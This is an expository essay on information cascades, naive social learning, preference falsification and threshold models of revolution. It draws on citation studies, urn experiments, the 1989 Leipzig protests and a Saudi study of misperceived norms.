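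Ten of the papers reported the data that mattered most. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and the other six contradicted or weakened it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these data. No one published a rebuttal of the other six papers' findings.

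Much of the apparent support for the claim passed through a few review papers. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting it, and 95 percent of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. One new citation can create thousands of chains, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation worked received two citations.

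Greenberg describes the myositis belief as "possibly an information cascade", and this description has some merit. Reading the original experiments takes time, so an author who finds several reviews in agreement may sensibly copy them. The version of the theory in which evidence takes effort to obtain fits this case better than the simple model does, because Greenberg thinks many authors may never have heard of the critical data, in which case they had no contrary signal to ignore.

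The laboratory behind the supportive papers can hardly have been following a crowd, since the claim had come largely from its own researchers and they knew of the contrary evidence. They had produced two of the six critical papers themselves. They never cited one of those two, although they cited other original data on the protein 104 times. Selective reporting is a simpler description of this than herding.

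Some of the citations were wrong. One study had found no sign of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and those three citations led to 7,848 chains of supporting citations. A related idea, that the protein builds up before other damage appears, began as a hypothesis, and papers later stated it as fact without any new experiment. Nine of the 37 citations for it were to papers that did not discuss the timing. Cascade models assume that people hear earlier speakers correctly, so these cases look more like the garbled messages that Jackson and colleagues describe.

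Omitting critical papers probably did more than misquotation to give the claim authority. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper supporting the claim also acknowledged the critical findings, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones. Authors also had reasons unrelated to learning to omit the critical papers. Agreeing with an accepted claim helps researchers publish papers and win grants, and eight of nine funded research proposals that Greenberg examined contained biased citation or invented facts.

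Sending authors the six critical papers might show how many had copied for lack of time and how many knew better, which the citation record alone cannot show. Those who had trusted the reviews should become less sure, and some should change what they write, while those protecting a grant or a reputation would have little reason to. Greenberg notes that cascades are supposed to collapse when someone exposes them, but suspects that medical beliefs may be harder to dislodge, since medical claims often persist after being contradicted.

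## How people learn from others in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the simplest cascade model into a game. The experimenters choose one of two urns without showing which. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A are of one kind, and two-thirds of those in urn B are of the other. Six people take turns privately seeing one ball from the chosen urn and then guessing aloud which urn it is. Later players hear the earlier guesses but don't see the balls behind them. A correct guess earns money.

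As in the model, the third person should copy the first two if their guesses agree. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made copying rational. With balls this informative, the theory implies that about one in five cascades settles on the wrong urn.

Some of the cascades broke, which the theory does not allow. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues reexamined 45 of Anderson and Holt's rounds in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. In 64 percent of them a cascade formed and lasted to the sixth person, and in 27 percent one formed and then collapsed. People whose ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

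Matching guesses alone cannot show whether a herd is also a cascade. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by measuring what participants believed as well as what they chose. In games of this type, participants name a cutoff before they see a private signal, which is a number between −10 and 10. They choose A if the number is above the cutoff and B if it is below. Someone who sets the cutoff at −10 will choose A whatever the number is, and is therefore in a cascade. Someone who sets it at −6 and then sees a 2 also chooses A, but would have chosen B after seeing a −8. Survey researchers could similarly ask people what evidence would change their minds.

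### Cascades that break and form again

Six people are too few to show how long a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues ran queues of 20 and 40 students at two Californian universities, with balls that indicated the right urn either five-ninths or two-thirds of the time. They counted a cascade as starting when one urn took a lead of two guesses, excluding guesses that in theory carry no information.

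| | p = 5/9, 20 people | p = 5/9, 40 people | p = 2/3, 20 people | p = 2/3, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 116 | 56 | 90 | 60 |
| Rounds with a single unbroken cascade | 5 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Average number of cascades per round | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Average length of a cascade, in people | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

According to the simple theory, each round should have had one cascade, and it should have lasted to the end. This happened in only 25 of the 322 rounds.

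On average, 84 percent of the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. The next person could infer this, and in about three-quarters of cases made a choice that matched their own ball. Breaks therefore revealed some private evidence to later participants. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct 21 percent of the time, while fewer than 6 percent of broken correct cascades were followed by a wrong one. Goeree and colleagues call this self-correction, but the term somewhat overstates the effect, because nearly four in five of the wrong cascades that broke formed again on the wrong urn.

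Dissent also cost little in this game, where a correct guess paid a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. With p = 5/9, a person who follows their own ball against a lead of two guesses lowers their chance of being right from 56 to 44 percent, which costs about ten cents on average. With p = 2/3, the average cost is 30 cents, and cascades lasted longer. In one extra session with p = 3/4, where the cost is 45 cents, 28 of 30 rounds had a single unbroken cascade.

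Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes would lose them more money. People are more likely to break a cascade when their own ball contradicts it, so every choice reveals a little about the chooser's ball, and in a long enough queue beliefs converge on the truth. A version in which people can also give their own ball too much weight predicts 7.3 cascades per round for the longer queues where each ball is weak evidence, close to the actual 7.5.

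Most people lose nothing if they are wrong about a secret plot in a distant capital. Under this model, cascades about such plots should break easily, as long as doubters have some evidence of their own and nobody punishes them for voicing their doubts.

### Do people follow others too little?

Breaking a cascade helps the people who come later, but it usually leaves the person who does it worse off. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) pooled data from 13 cascade experiments to measure how often participants broke a cascade against their own interest. The data include 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to an extract in *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

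Weizsäcker used the results to estimate which choice paid best in each situation. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own signal, most did not. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, although any odds above even should have been enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that participants earned 53 percent of the possible payoff in these situations.

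This stubbornness would make a crowd more accurate. Suppose that p = 0.6 and that two more people have visibly favoured "true" than "false". A person whose own signal favours "false" puts the odds that the signal is wrong at 1.5 to one, so someone who needs odds of two to one to abandon it will stick with it. If everyone behaves like this and knows that others do, a cascade starts at a lead of three instead of two, and is right 77 percent of the time instead of 69.

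Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the signals were, even though the experimenters had told participants the true figures. They showed that this can make rational behaviour look irrational. With more data and a revised method, they still found that people give their own signals too much weight, though the effect was smaller than Weizsäcker had reported. In a later experiment by De Filippis and colleagues, people overweighted their own signal only when it conflicted with what others had done.

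Another problem is that the game lets participants follow others too little but hardly too much. Cavatorta and colleagues point out that following the majority is the right choice as soon as it leads by two, and at least no worse than the alternative when it leads by one. Their own experiment, described earlier, allowed both mistakes, and participants in the larger groups made both. They gave their own signal too little weight when they saw nobody choosing the visible option, and too much when they saw many people choosing it.

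### Learning from people who know nothing extra

*Learning Through Imitation*, the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether people benefit from seeing others' choices when they can see all of the evidence themselves. Its 606 participants played ten games of twenty rounds each, mostly in groups of eight. In every round they guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, and then each saw a new ball that matched the urn's main colour 60 percent of the time. The computer kept a table of everything they had seen, so they did not have to remember it. Participants earned 20 dollars if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct and 5 dollars if it was wrong.

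| What participants saw besides their own balls | Participants | Ideal accuracy in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 81% |
| Others' guesses | 136 | 90% |
| Others' balls | 82 | over 99% |
| Others' balls and guesses | 152 | over 99% |

The remaining participants played in groups of four, to test the effect of group size.

Seeing others' guesses raised participants' accuracy by about 8 percentage points, averaged over the rounds. By round 13, these participants were more accurate than isolated participants were in round 20. Seeing others' balls instead of their guesses raised accuracy by about another 8 points.

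In the last two rows of the table, participants who saw the guesses as well as everyone's balls were correct about 5 percentage points more often than those who saw only the balls, and they agreed with each other more. This is surprising because the guesses add no information when all the balls are visible, so a perfect reasoner would ignore them.

This effect is less certain than the others. Its standard error is 2.8 points, so the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The group that saw only others' balls had just three sessions, all online, whereas half of the comparison sessions were in a laboratory. But online and laboratory sessions that gave participants the same information had similar results.

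The benefit most likely arises because people count badly, and seeing the guess of someone who counted correctly can help them correct their mistakes. When one colour was well ahead, participants followed the balls and paid little attention to other people's guesses. When the count was close, participants who saw only the balls chose the leading colour 73 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who also saw others' guesses.

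A simple formula reproduces most of these results. Each person gives a score to red:

score = β × (red balls − green balls) ÷ (all balls)^ψ + γ × (one other person's last guess)

Here the other person is a group member picked at random, whose guess counts as +1 for red and −1 for green. The higher the score, the more likely the participant is to guess red. γ measures how strongly people copy. It should be zero when everyone's balls are visible, but the estimate is 0.65, compared with 0.97 when participants could see only the guesses.

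People who relied more on others in close cases also did better. Among those with low scores on a short reasoning test, people who imitated more were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who imitated less. This is weak evidence that imitation helped, since the people who imitated more may just have been paying more attention. Evdokimov and Garfagnini ran a similar game with pairs and found no clear benefit from seeing a partner's guesses, perhaps because one partner's guesses are a poor check on the other's.

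### Counting the same evidence twice

Participants in that experiment did not need to work out what a guess was based on. When people see only each other's opinions, they may make a worse mistake called naive inference, which means treating copied views as independent evidence.

With p = 0.6, each favourable signal multiplies the odds by 1.5. Someone who treats ten reports from a cascade as ten independent signals therefore reaches odds of about 58 to one, the 98 percent mentioned earlier, when the correct probability is 69 percent. They would then need ten contrary signals to return to even odds, whereas someone who had judged the reports correctly would need two.

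Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin have studied what happens when everyone in a queue reasons this way. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) describes the two versions of Eyster and Rabin's theory. In the 2010 version, each person uses Bayes' rule correctly but assumes that everyone ahead of them relied only on a private signal. The 2014 version covers milder cases, in which people give earlier opinions too much total weight but don't count each one in full.

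The example below illustrates the stronger version. Eight people announce in turn how likely a claim is to be true, with p = 0.6. Only the first and fourth have favourable signals. In the careful queue, each person combines their own signal with the latest announcement, which already includes all the earlier evidence. In the naive queue, each person combines their own signal with every announcement so far.

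| Speaker | Private signal | Careful queue | Naive queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | against | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | against | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | for | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | against | 40% | 69% |
| 6 | against | 31% | 84% |
| 7 | against | 23% | 96% |
| 8 | against | 16% | 99.8% |

Six of the eight signals are unfavourable, and the naive queue ends up all but certain that the claim is true.

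The reason lies in how often each signal gets counted. Let s stand for the strength of a person's signal, positive if favourable and negative if not, and let a stand for their announcement, both measured so that independent evidence simply adds up (the logarithm of the odds). In the naive queue,

a₁ = s₁

a₂ = s₂ + s₁

a₃ = s₃ + s₂ + 2s₁

a₄ = s₄ + s₃ + 2s₂ + 4s₁

The weight on the first signal doubles with each new speaker, and from the second speaker on it equals the weight on all the later signals together. If all signals are equally strong, the later ones can at most bring the queue back to even odds, even if they all contradict the first. Once one later signal agrees with the first, the queue starts moving towards certainty. It therefore almost always ends up convinced of what the first signal indicated, and with p = 0.6 it is wrong 40 percent of the time.

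Stating exact probabilities keeps careful people out of cascades, but naive people can still fall into them. Naive people who decide in turn can also become nearly certain of a wrong answer, whereas people in a rational cascade based on weak signals stay only moderately confident.

Avoiding the mistake sometimes means treating an opinion as evidence for the opposite view, which Eyster and Rabin call anti-imitation. Suppose several financial analysts read each other's reports every day before writing their own. If all of yesterday's reports were glowing and one of today's is only good, the analyst who wrote it has probably learned something bad. Few people would naturally read a favourable report as bad news.

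### An experiment in which other people's answers did harm

Eyster and colleagues tested whether people make this correction in an experiment with 168 students at University College London. Each student's private signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips. Students had to estimate the sum of everyone's signals so far, including their own. They could see the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. An exact answer earned £24, and each unit of error reduced this by 25 pence.

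When students answered one at a time, they only had to add their own signal to the previous answer, and three-quarters of them did. They earned £18.25 on average, a little more than the £16.99 they would have earned by entering only their own signal.

In the other treatment, four students answered at once in each of six periods, which made the sums much harder. Everyone in the second period should add the four first-period answers to their own signal, so the four second-period answers all include the same four first-period signals. Someone in the third period who adds up the second-period answers has counted each of those signals four times, and needs to subtract the first-period total three times to correct this.

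About 35 percent of third-period answers and about 10 percent of later ones followed the correct rule. By the third period the average student was giving the earliest signals three times their proper weight, and by the sixth nearly twenty times. In one game the correct final answers lay between −30 and −2. One student entered −34, and the other three entered −1,654, −1,732 and −2,046. The student who entered −2,046 had applied the correct rule, but it failed because the earlier students had not.

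Students in this treatment earned £14.93 on average, but would have earned £18.32 by ignoring everyone else. The gap was wider in the last three periods, when they earned £8.90 and could have earned £16.60. Eyster and colleagues believe this was the first experiment in which the chance to learn from others left people worse off on average.

Even when people answer one at a time, those late in a longer queue would probably do worse than if they had relied only on their own signals. Eyster and colleagues simulated 48 turns using the mix of habits they had observed. The last person earned £8.26 on average, compared with £11.87 for someone who used only their own signals.

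The size of the errors partly reflects the task. A running total can grow without limit, whereas a probability stops at 100 percent, and the students didn't find out how wrong they were until the end. Eyster and colleagues also concede that adding numbers may be unlike judging what other people believe. People might handle repetition better in ordinary life, or worse, since real conversations rarely make the source of an opinion so clear.

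There is some evidence that people handle overlapping information poorly. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) showed that people tend to neglect the correlation between pieces of evidence, treating them as if they were separate. For example, three news articles might each combine the same leaked memo with a different interview. A reader who averages the articles' conclusions counts the memo three times and each interview once.

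Psychologists have found something similar with written sources. In four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the sources agreeing on it all relied on one primary source as when each relied on a different one. This was true even immediately after they had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. People may therefore understand the principle but fail to apply it, so telling them that a story has only one source might not reduce their confidence much.

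### Averaging friends' opinions

Few people hear opinions in a queue. They talk to the same friends again and again. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple rule for this in 1974, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their friends' opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t conversations, and the weights wᵢ₁ to wᵢₙ add up to one. The rule makes sense the first time, when each friend's opinion contains new information. After that, friends are partly repeating what they heard earlier, but the rule gives their opinions the same weight as before.

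Suppose Ann knows nine people who don't know one another. Ann is certain that a claim is true, and the others each think it is 40 percent likely. Everyone then replaces their opinion with the average of their own and those of the people they know, so Ann averages ten opinions and each friend averages two. If they keep doing this, all ten settle at 61 percent, although their starting opinions averaged 46 percent.

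In a network like this one, where friendships run both ways, a person's influence on the final opinion is proportional to the number of opinions they average. Ann's share is 10 ÷ (10 + 9 × 2), or 36 percent, and each friend's is 7 percent. Even with a million friends, Ann's share would be about a third, so the final opinion would still depend heavily on her evidence. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that a large population following this rule arrives at the truth if people start with independent and unbiased estimates, as long as the influence of even the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

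People who repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others never become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. If ten friends all begin 60 percent confident in a claim, averaging keeps them there, whereas treating each repetition as fresh evidence would move them towards 100. A researcher could therefore tell the two habits apart by checking whether confidence grows when moderate believers talk only to each other.

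People seem to use something like DeGroot's rule. Eyster and colleagues cite a network experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri in which participants chose between two answers. A model in which everyone followed a version of the rule fitted their choices better than any model in which some were fully rational.

### Why both mistakes occur

Weizsäcker's participants relied too little on other people, while those of Eyster and colleagues relied on them far too much. Both results could occur if people treat each opinion they hear as worth less than their own evidence, but fail to notice that later speakers were copying earlier ones.

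For instance, someone might give each "true" the weight of 0.4 of a private signal, with p = 0.6. Two such reports then count as 0.8 of a signal, so a person with a contrary signal sticks with it, although they should follow the others. Ten reports count as four signals and make a listener without a signal 84 percent confident, although 69 percent would be right. In this example, people give too little weight to a group of fewer than five and too much to a group of more than five.

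The Strasbourg experiment by Koessler and colleagues fits this account, since many students resisted a small majority but became overconfident as it grew. Goeree and colleagues also found that the longer cascades lasted, the less likely they were to break. Trusting a longer cascade more is partly reasonable, because if people sometimes break cascades, a cascade's survival is weak evidence that it is right. But the Strasbourg students' confidence rose by more than this evidence could justify.

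People can also prefer others' guesses to evidence of their own when they have to choose between them. In another urn experiment, each participant could see either a ball or the earlier guesses, but not both. Many chose the guesses by the third turn. This was too early, because the first two guesses are no more informative than a ball. With p = 0.6, someone who follows them, and tosses a coin if they split, is right 60 percent of the time, as is someone who looks at a ball. Copying also made the guesses less useful to the fourth person, who often failed to allow for it. So people may stick to a private signal once they have it, even if they aren't especially keen to get one.

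Public opinion is more like the treatment with four people at a time than the single queue. Many people speak at once after hearing the same earlier speakers, and a listener rarely knows who influenced whom. Most listeners also have no private signal about a distant event, so they have little evidence of their own to overvalue. Double counting is therefore probably the more important mistake outside the laboratory. If so, widely shared beliefs should often be held more confidently, and be harder to overturn, than the rational cascade model predicts.

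These games are still only loosely comparable to the spread of political opinions. In all of them, an urn or a coin determines the right answer, and participants have no political loyalties at stake and no reason to distrust one another.

Economists call people who do not realise how much others copy "misspecified" learners, because they are wrong about how others form opinions. Recent work suggests that more contact can make a population of such learners less accurate. These naive learners become more likely to settle on the wrong answer as they observe more of those who spoke before them, and as separate groups become better connected. If groups stay partly separate, different early signals can leave them in lasting disagreement even though everyone is trying to find the truth. In an experiment based on this theory, learning from others improved accuracy twice as much in sparse networks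 as in dense ones, which fits naive inference and contradicts the rational model.

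## Reputational cascades: saying what others seem to think

In the models so far, everyone reports what they think is most likely to be true. But people also say things to please others or to stay out of trouble. Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to publicly state views they don't privately hold. In *Preference Falsification*, Sunstein (2025) describes a friend who asked a senator she knew why he had voted against her appointment. He replied that "more people supported you than voted for you".

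A reputational cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which people voice the apparently dominant view to gain approval or avoid blame. Kuran and Sunstein imagine one that follows a waste spill. Journalists and politicians seeking recognition denounce the industry responsible. The first people to notice join in to look virtuous, and as the criticism grows, more people hear it and do the same. The process ends when the news has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation to join in. It spreads gradually, rather than all at once, only because people differ in how closely they follow the news and how much they mind disapproval.

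In a reputational cascade, people treat the views of others as a guide to what they can safely say, not as evidence of what is true. Every public statement about the spill can therefore change without anyone learning anything about it or changing their private beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein think a purely reputational cascade is as unrealistic as a purely informational one, because most people also want to be truthful.

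The pressure can be mild. At Love Canal, anyone who advised against action had to justify that advice at length, while those who called for an emergency did not have to explain themselves, so a doubter might agree just to be left alone.

### Kuran's threshold model

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains surprise revolutions with a model in which each person publicly sides with either the government or the opposition. People choose based on reputation, since siding with a party brings more rewards the more supporters it has, and integrity, since it is unpleasant to support something one privately dislikes. They don't consider whether the revolution would succeed, because one person's support makes almost no difference to that.

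Let S be the share of people expected to support the opposition, and let x be how much a person privately favours it, from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, reputation and integrity count equally and both rise in a straight line:

value of siding with the government = (1 − S) + (1 − x)

value of siding with the opposition = S + x

Once S reaches 1 − x, that person's threshold, publicly joining the opposition is at least as attractive as supporting the government. Someone with x = 0.8 clearly wants the government gone but will keep supporting it in public until 20 percent of the population has come out against it.

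Helbing, in *Mentos Regimes*, restates Kuran's example of a society of ten. Each number is how many people must already be protesting before that person joins:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, and nobody follows. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad experience with the government and becomes willing to join a single protester:

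0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

Now there are two protesters, which is enough to bring out the third person. Three are enough for the fourth, and so on until all but the last of the ten are protesting. A small change in one person's feelings has turned a lone protest into one that nearly everyone joins. *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* (2011), a Duck of Minerva blog post written during the Arab Spring, gives a simpler version in which nobody protests at first and one person's outburst eventually brings out everyone.

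The general level of anger is a poor guide to what will happen. Suppose that in the original society the seven people with thresholds of 3 or more all become angrier, and each threshold falls by one:

0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9

Seven people out of ten now dislike the government more than they did, and the lone protester is still alone.

Kuran's theory takes integrity into account, unlike an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join whichever side offers them more. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once when the revolution of 1978–79 gained ground. Some held out at great risk even after he had fallen, presumably because they believed in him.

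### Eastern Europe in 1989

The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who put a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. Havel assumed that the greengrocer cared nothing for the slogan and displayed it to show obedience. But each sign like this made the next shopkeeper a little more likely to think that everyone else had accepted the system.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the threshold model to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. By hiding their dislike of communism, people there had "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chance of a successful uprising. Poland's communists lost an election in June 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria that summer, and the Berlin Wall fell in November. Kuran argued that each success made opposition look safer to people who had long wanted change.

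Kuran's main evidence is how few people saw such revolutions coming, and the 1989 paper has good examples from Iran. Sixteen months before the monarchy fell, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. If even Khomeini misjudged the situation, public behaviour must have been a poor guide to what people would do.

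That does not prove their private views had been hostile all along. Their opinions might have changed quickly, or they might have kept the same opinions and become less afraid for some outside reason. In 1989 one obvious reason was that Mikhail Gorbachev had made Soviet troops much less likely to rescue the region's governments. Asking people afterwards does not help much, since supporters of a fallen regime have good reason to say they always opposed it.

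Some polls were taken before the revolution, and they are better evidence. In East Germany, the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig questioned large groups in writing to keep their answers anonymous. In its surveys, young people's attachment to the state fell steeply in the late 1980s, so private preferences were not fixed, although Kuran's 1989 model assumes they are. The public knew little of such results. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion warned pollsters not to show the bulletin even to their "friends and acquaintances".

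### What the Leipzig crowds revealed

In June 1953, half a million East Germans rebelled, and the authorities crushed the revolt by force. Mass demonstrations did not return until the autumn of 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) recounts that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Wall fell.

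Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, explained these marches by what people learned from turnout. Each person had some private experience of the regime, perhaps a bad hospital or an arrested cousin, but didn't know how typical it was. A crowd larger than expected showed that discontent was widespread, which hurt the government and drew in more people. A crowd smaller than expected had the opposite effect, even if it was large.

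Who marched also mattered. Suppose a city has 10,000 moderates, of whom 2 percent march if most people find the regime tolerable and 6 percent march if most do not. Committed activists march in either case, and everyone knows roughly how many activists there are.

| Known activists | Turnout if the regime is tolerable | Turnout if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 3,000 | 3,200 | 3,600 |

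A march of 1,600 in the first case is bad news for the government, while a march of 3,200 in the second is good news, because only the moderates' turnout reveals anything new.

Lohmann traced 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. The first cycle exposed how bad the regime was, which destroyed its hold on power. Marches after that could reveal little more, and they slowly died out over the later cycles.

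Lohmann calls this an informational cascade, but on this reading people's choices began to reveal what decades of silence had concealed, which is social learning and nearly the opposite of a cascade in the strict sense. The long silence beforehand looks more like a cascade.

The growth of the crowds fits this account, but it fits declining fear equally well. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched past armed police and troops, who did not shoot, so anyone watching could conclude that the next march would be safer. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes one protester who remembered walking into the crowd alone: "I saw police but felt no fear." That is roughly what we would expect someone to feel when crossing a threshold, but it doesn't show whether the protester had changed their mind about the government.

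### Why would anyone march?

If people march to change the outcome, each needs some chance of making the difference. Lohmann's 1997 essay gives an example with ten people, in which the regime falls if at least three march. Each person gains 1 if it falls and loses a private amount by marching, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person marches if that loss is below the chance that exactly two of the other nine will march, because one more marcher is decisive only in that case.

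There are three consistent outcomes. In the first, nobody marches and the regime survives. In the second, each person marches with a probability of 3.6 percent, and the regime falls with a probability of about half a percent. In the third, those probabilities are 28 percent and about 57 percent. The grievances and costs are the same in all three cases, and only people's expectations of each other differ.

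Lohmann was arguing against the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who held that people protested because they overestimated their own influence. Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had expected their participation to matter. Lohmann objected that these people already knew the protests had succeeded, which may have influenced their answers. Opp replied that surveys are better evidence of what protesters thought than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions.

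Lohmann is surely right on the narrow point about hindsight, but the larger problem remains that one more person in a crowd of 300,000 is very unlikely to be decisive. Lohmann's essay acknowledges that turnouts of that size are a challenge for this kind of theory. Kuran's version avoids the problem because people in it speak out once doing so is safe enough and hiding their views has become more unpleasant than speaking.

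Kuran's theory also explains why people who privately liked the old order joined the opposition once it was winning. It doesn't explain as well why the marches faded after they succeeded, or why the presence of ordinary people mattered so much. The model gives more weight to influential people, but not to those whose presence is surprising. Lohmann's theory explains both. Helbing doubts the point about ordinary people, since a single desperate act can set off a mass movement, as when the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire. Onlookers may also be unable to tell an extremist from anyone else.

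Expected turnout matters in both theories, and researchers can test its effect directly. The University of Cologne's *Group size and willingness to demonstrate are related* reports experiments before rallies in Germany in which the expected size of people's own side affected their willingness to attend, while the size of the counter-demonstration did not. According to *Group size and protest mobilization across movements and countermovements*, the prospect of a bigger crowd made left-wing supporters keener to go and right-wing supporters less keen. The right-wing result fits poorly with a simple threshold model, in which a bigger expected crowd makes people more willing to join. Perhaps some people stay at home when they think enough others will go. But Germany today does not punish people for attending rallies, so safety in numbers matters much less than it did in Leipzig.

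### Silence and misjudged majorities

People who disagree with the apparent majority can keep quiet instead of lying. In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the "spiral of silence", in which people who think their view is losing ground fall silent for fear of isolation, so the view seems rarer still and more of its supporters fall silent. This fits easily into a threshold model, in which each person speaks only if enough others seem to agree. Mark Granovetter and Roland Soong made the connection in 1988, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

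In 2018 Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a small correlation, about 0.1, between thinking that others agree and being willing to voice a political opinion. If half the population felt supported and half did not, that would correspond to about 55 percent of the first group speaking up and 45 percent of the second. The effect was larger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours. Fear of isolation is the proposed reason for the link, but these figures concern only perceived support. They give little reason to think that ordinary social disapproval alone can silence most of a majority.

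But even a little silence can mislead people about what others think. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people misjudge what most people think. *Now out of Never* traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport in 1924. Pluralistic ignorance differs from preference falsification because a person can be honest about their own views and still be wrong about other people's.

The best-known experiment on this took place in Saudi Arabia, where women needed a male guardian's approval to take a job. Under 15 percent of women were in the labour market in 2017, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and how many of the other men in their session would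 say yes. About 87 percent said yes, but on average the men guessed that 63 percent would.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service.

| | Men not told | Men told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed their wife up | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for an outside job months later | 6% | 16% |
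| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

The number of wives with jobs outside the home did not rise by a statistically significant amount. In a separate experiment, telling women the men's real views led more of them to choose a job outside the home over a similar one they could do from home.

Most of the men already thought women should be allowed to work, so the information probably worked by changing what they expected their neighbours to say. Learning may also have played a part, because a man who hears that nearly everyone approves might conclude that working outside the home is less risky for his wife than he had thought.

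People don't misjudge others' views in this way on every question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the result for women's employment in general, but found a markedly different pattern on three questions about how a mother's job affects her family. Publishing the true figures may therefore encourage change on one question but have no effect on a closely related one, or even discourage change there.

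### When people know that others are rewarded for agreeing

A listener who knows that speakers face social pressure can take it into account when interpreting what they say. In *Moral Inversion*, Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) add a known reward for endorsing one side to the usual model, in which people with private signals act in turn. Their opening example is the Dreyfus affair, in which French opinion condemned an innocent officer and applauded the real spy.

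Ann and Bob again have signals that are right 60 percent of the time, and being right is worth 1. Saying "true" now earns an extra 0.1 whether or not the claim is true, so a person says "false" only if they are more than 55 percent sure that the claim is false. Ann still follows her own signal. If she says "true" and Bob's signal disagrees, he thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the extra reward leads him to say "true". One endorsement is now enough to start a cascade, instead of two.

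If the claim is false, the queue now settles on "true" 53 percent of the time instead of 31. A consensus on "true" is right 60 percent of the time instead of 69. Once the reward exceeds 0.2, everyone says "true" from the start, and a listener learns nothing from their agreement. Everyone in the queue knows about the reward and discounts what they hear accordingly, so gullibility doesn't explain these results.

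Gradwohl and colleagues show that a larger reward can make a false consensus less likely when strong private evidence is common enough. Without the reward, a single endorsement might be convincing enough to start a cascade. The reward makes listeners trust that endorsement less, so they wait for more evidence. But a big enough reward always does harm.

### Is conformity from fear fragile?

The threshold model shows when Bikhchandani and colleagues are right that conformity enforced by punishment is sturdier than an information cascade. Compare Kuran's original society with a second one:

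0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

Two societies each have one protester and nine people who publicly support the government. In the first, one small change of heart is enough to bring out nearly everyone. In the second, some people have a threshold of 4, meaning they join once four others are protesting. If one of them becomes willing to join a single protester, the protest stops at two. Three of them would have to change at once for others to follow. An observer who sees only public behaviour can't tell the two societies apart.

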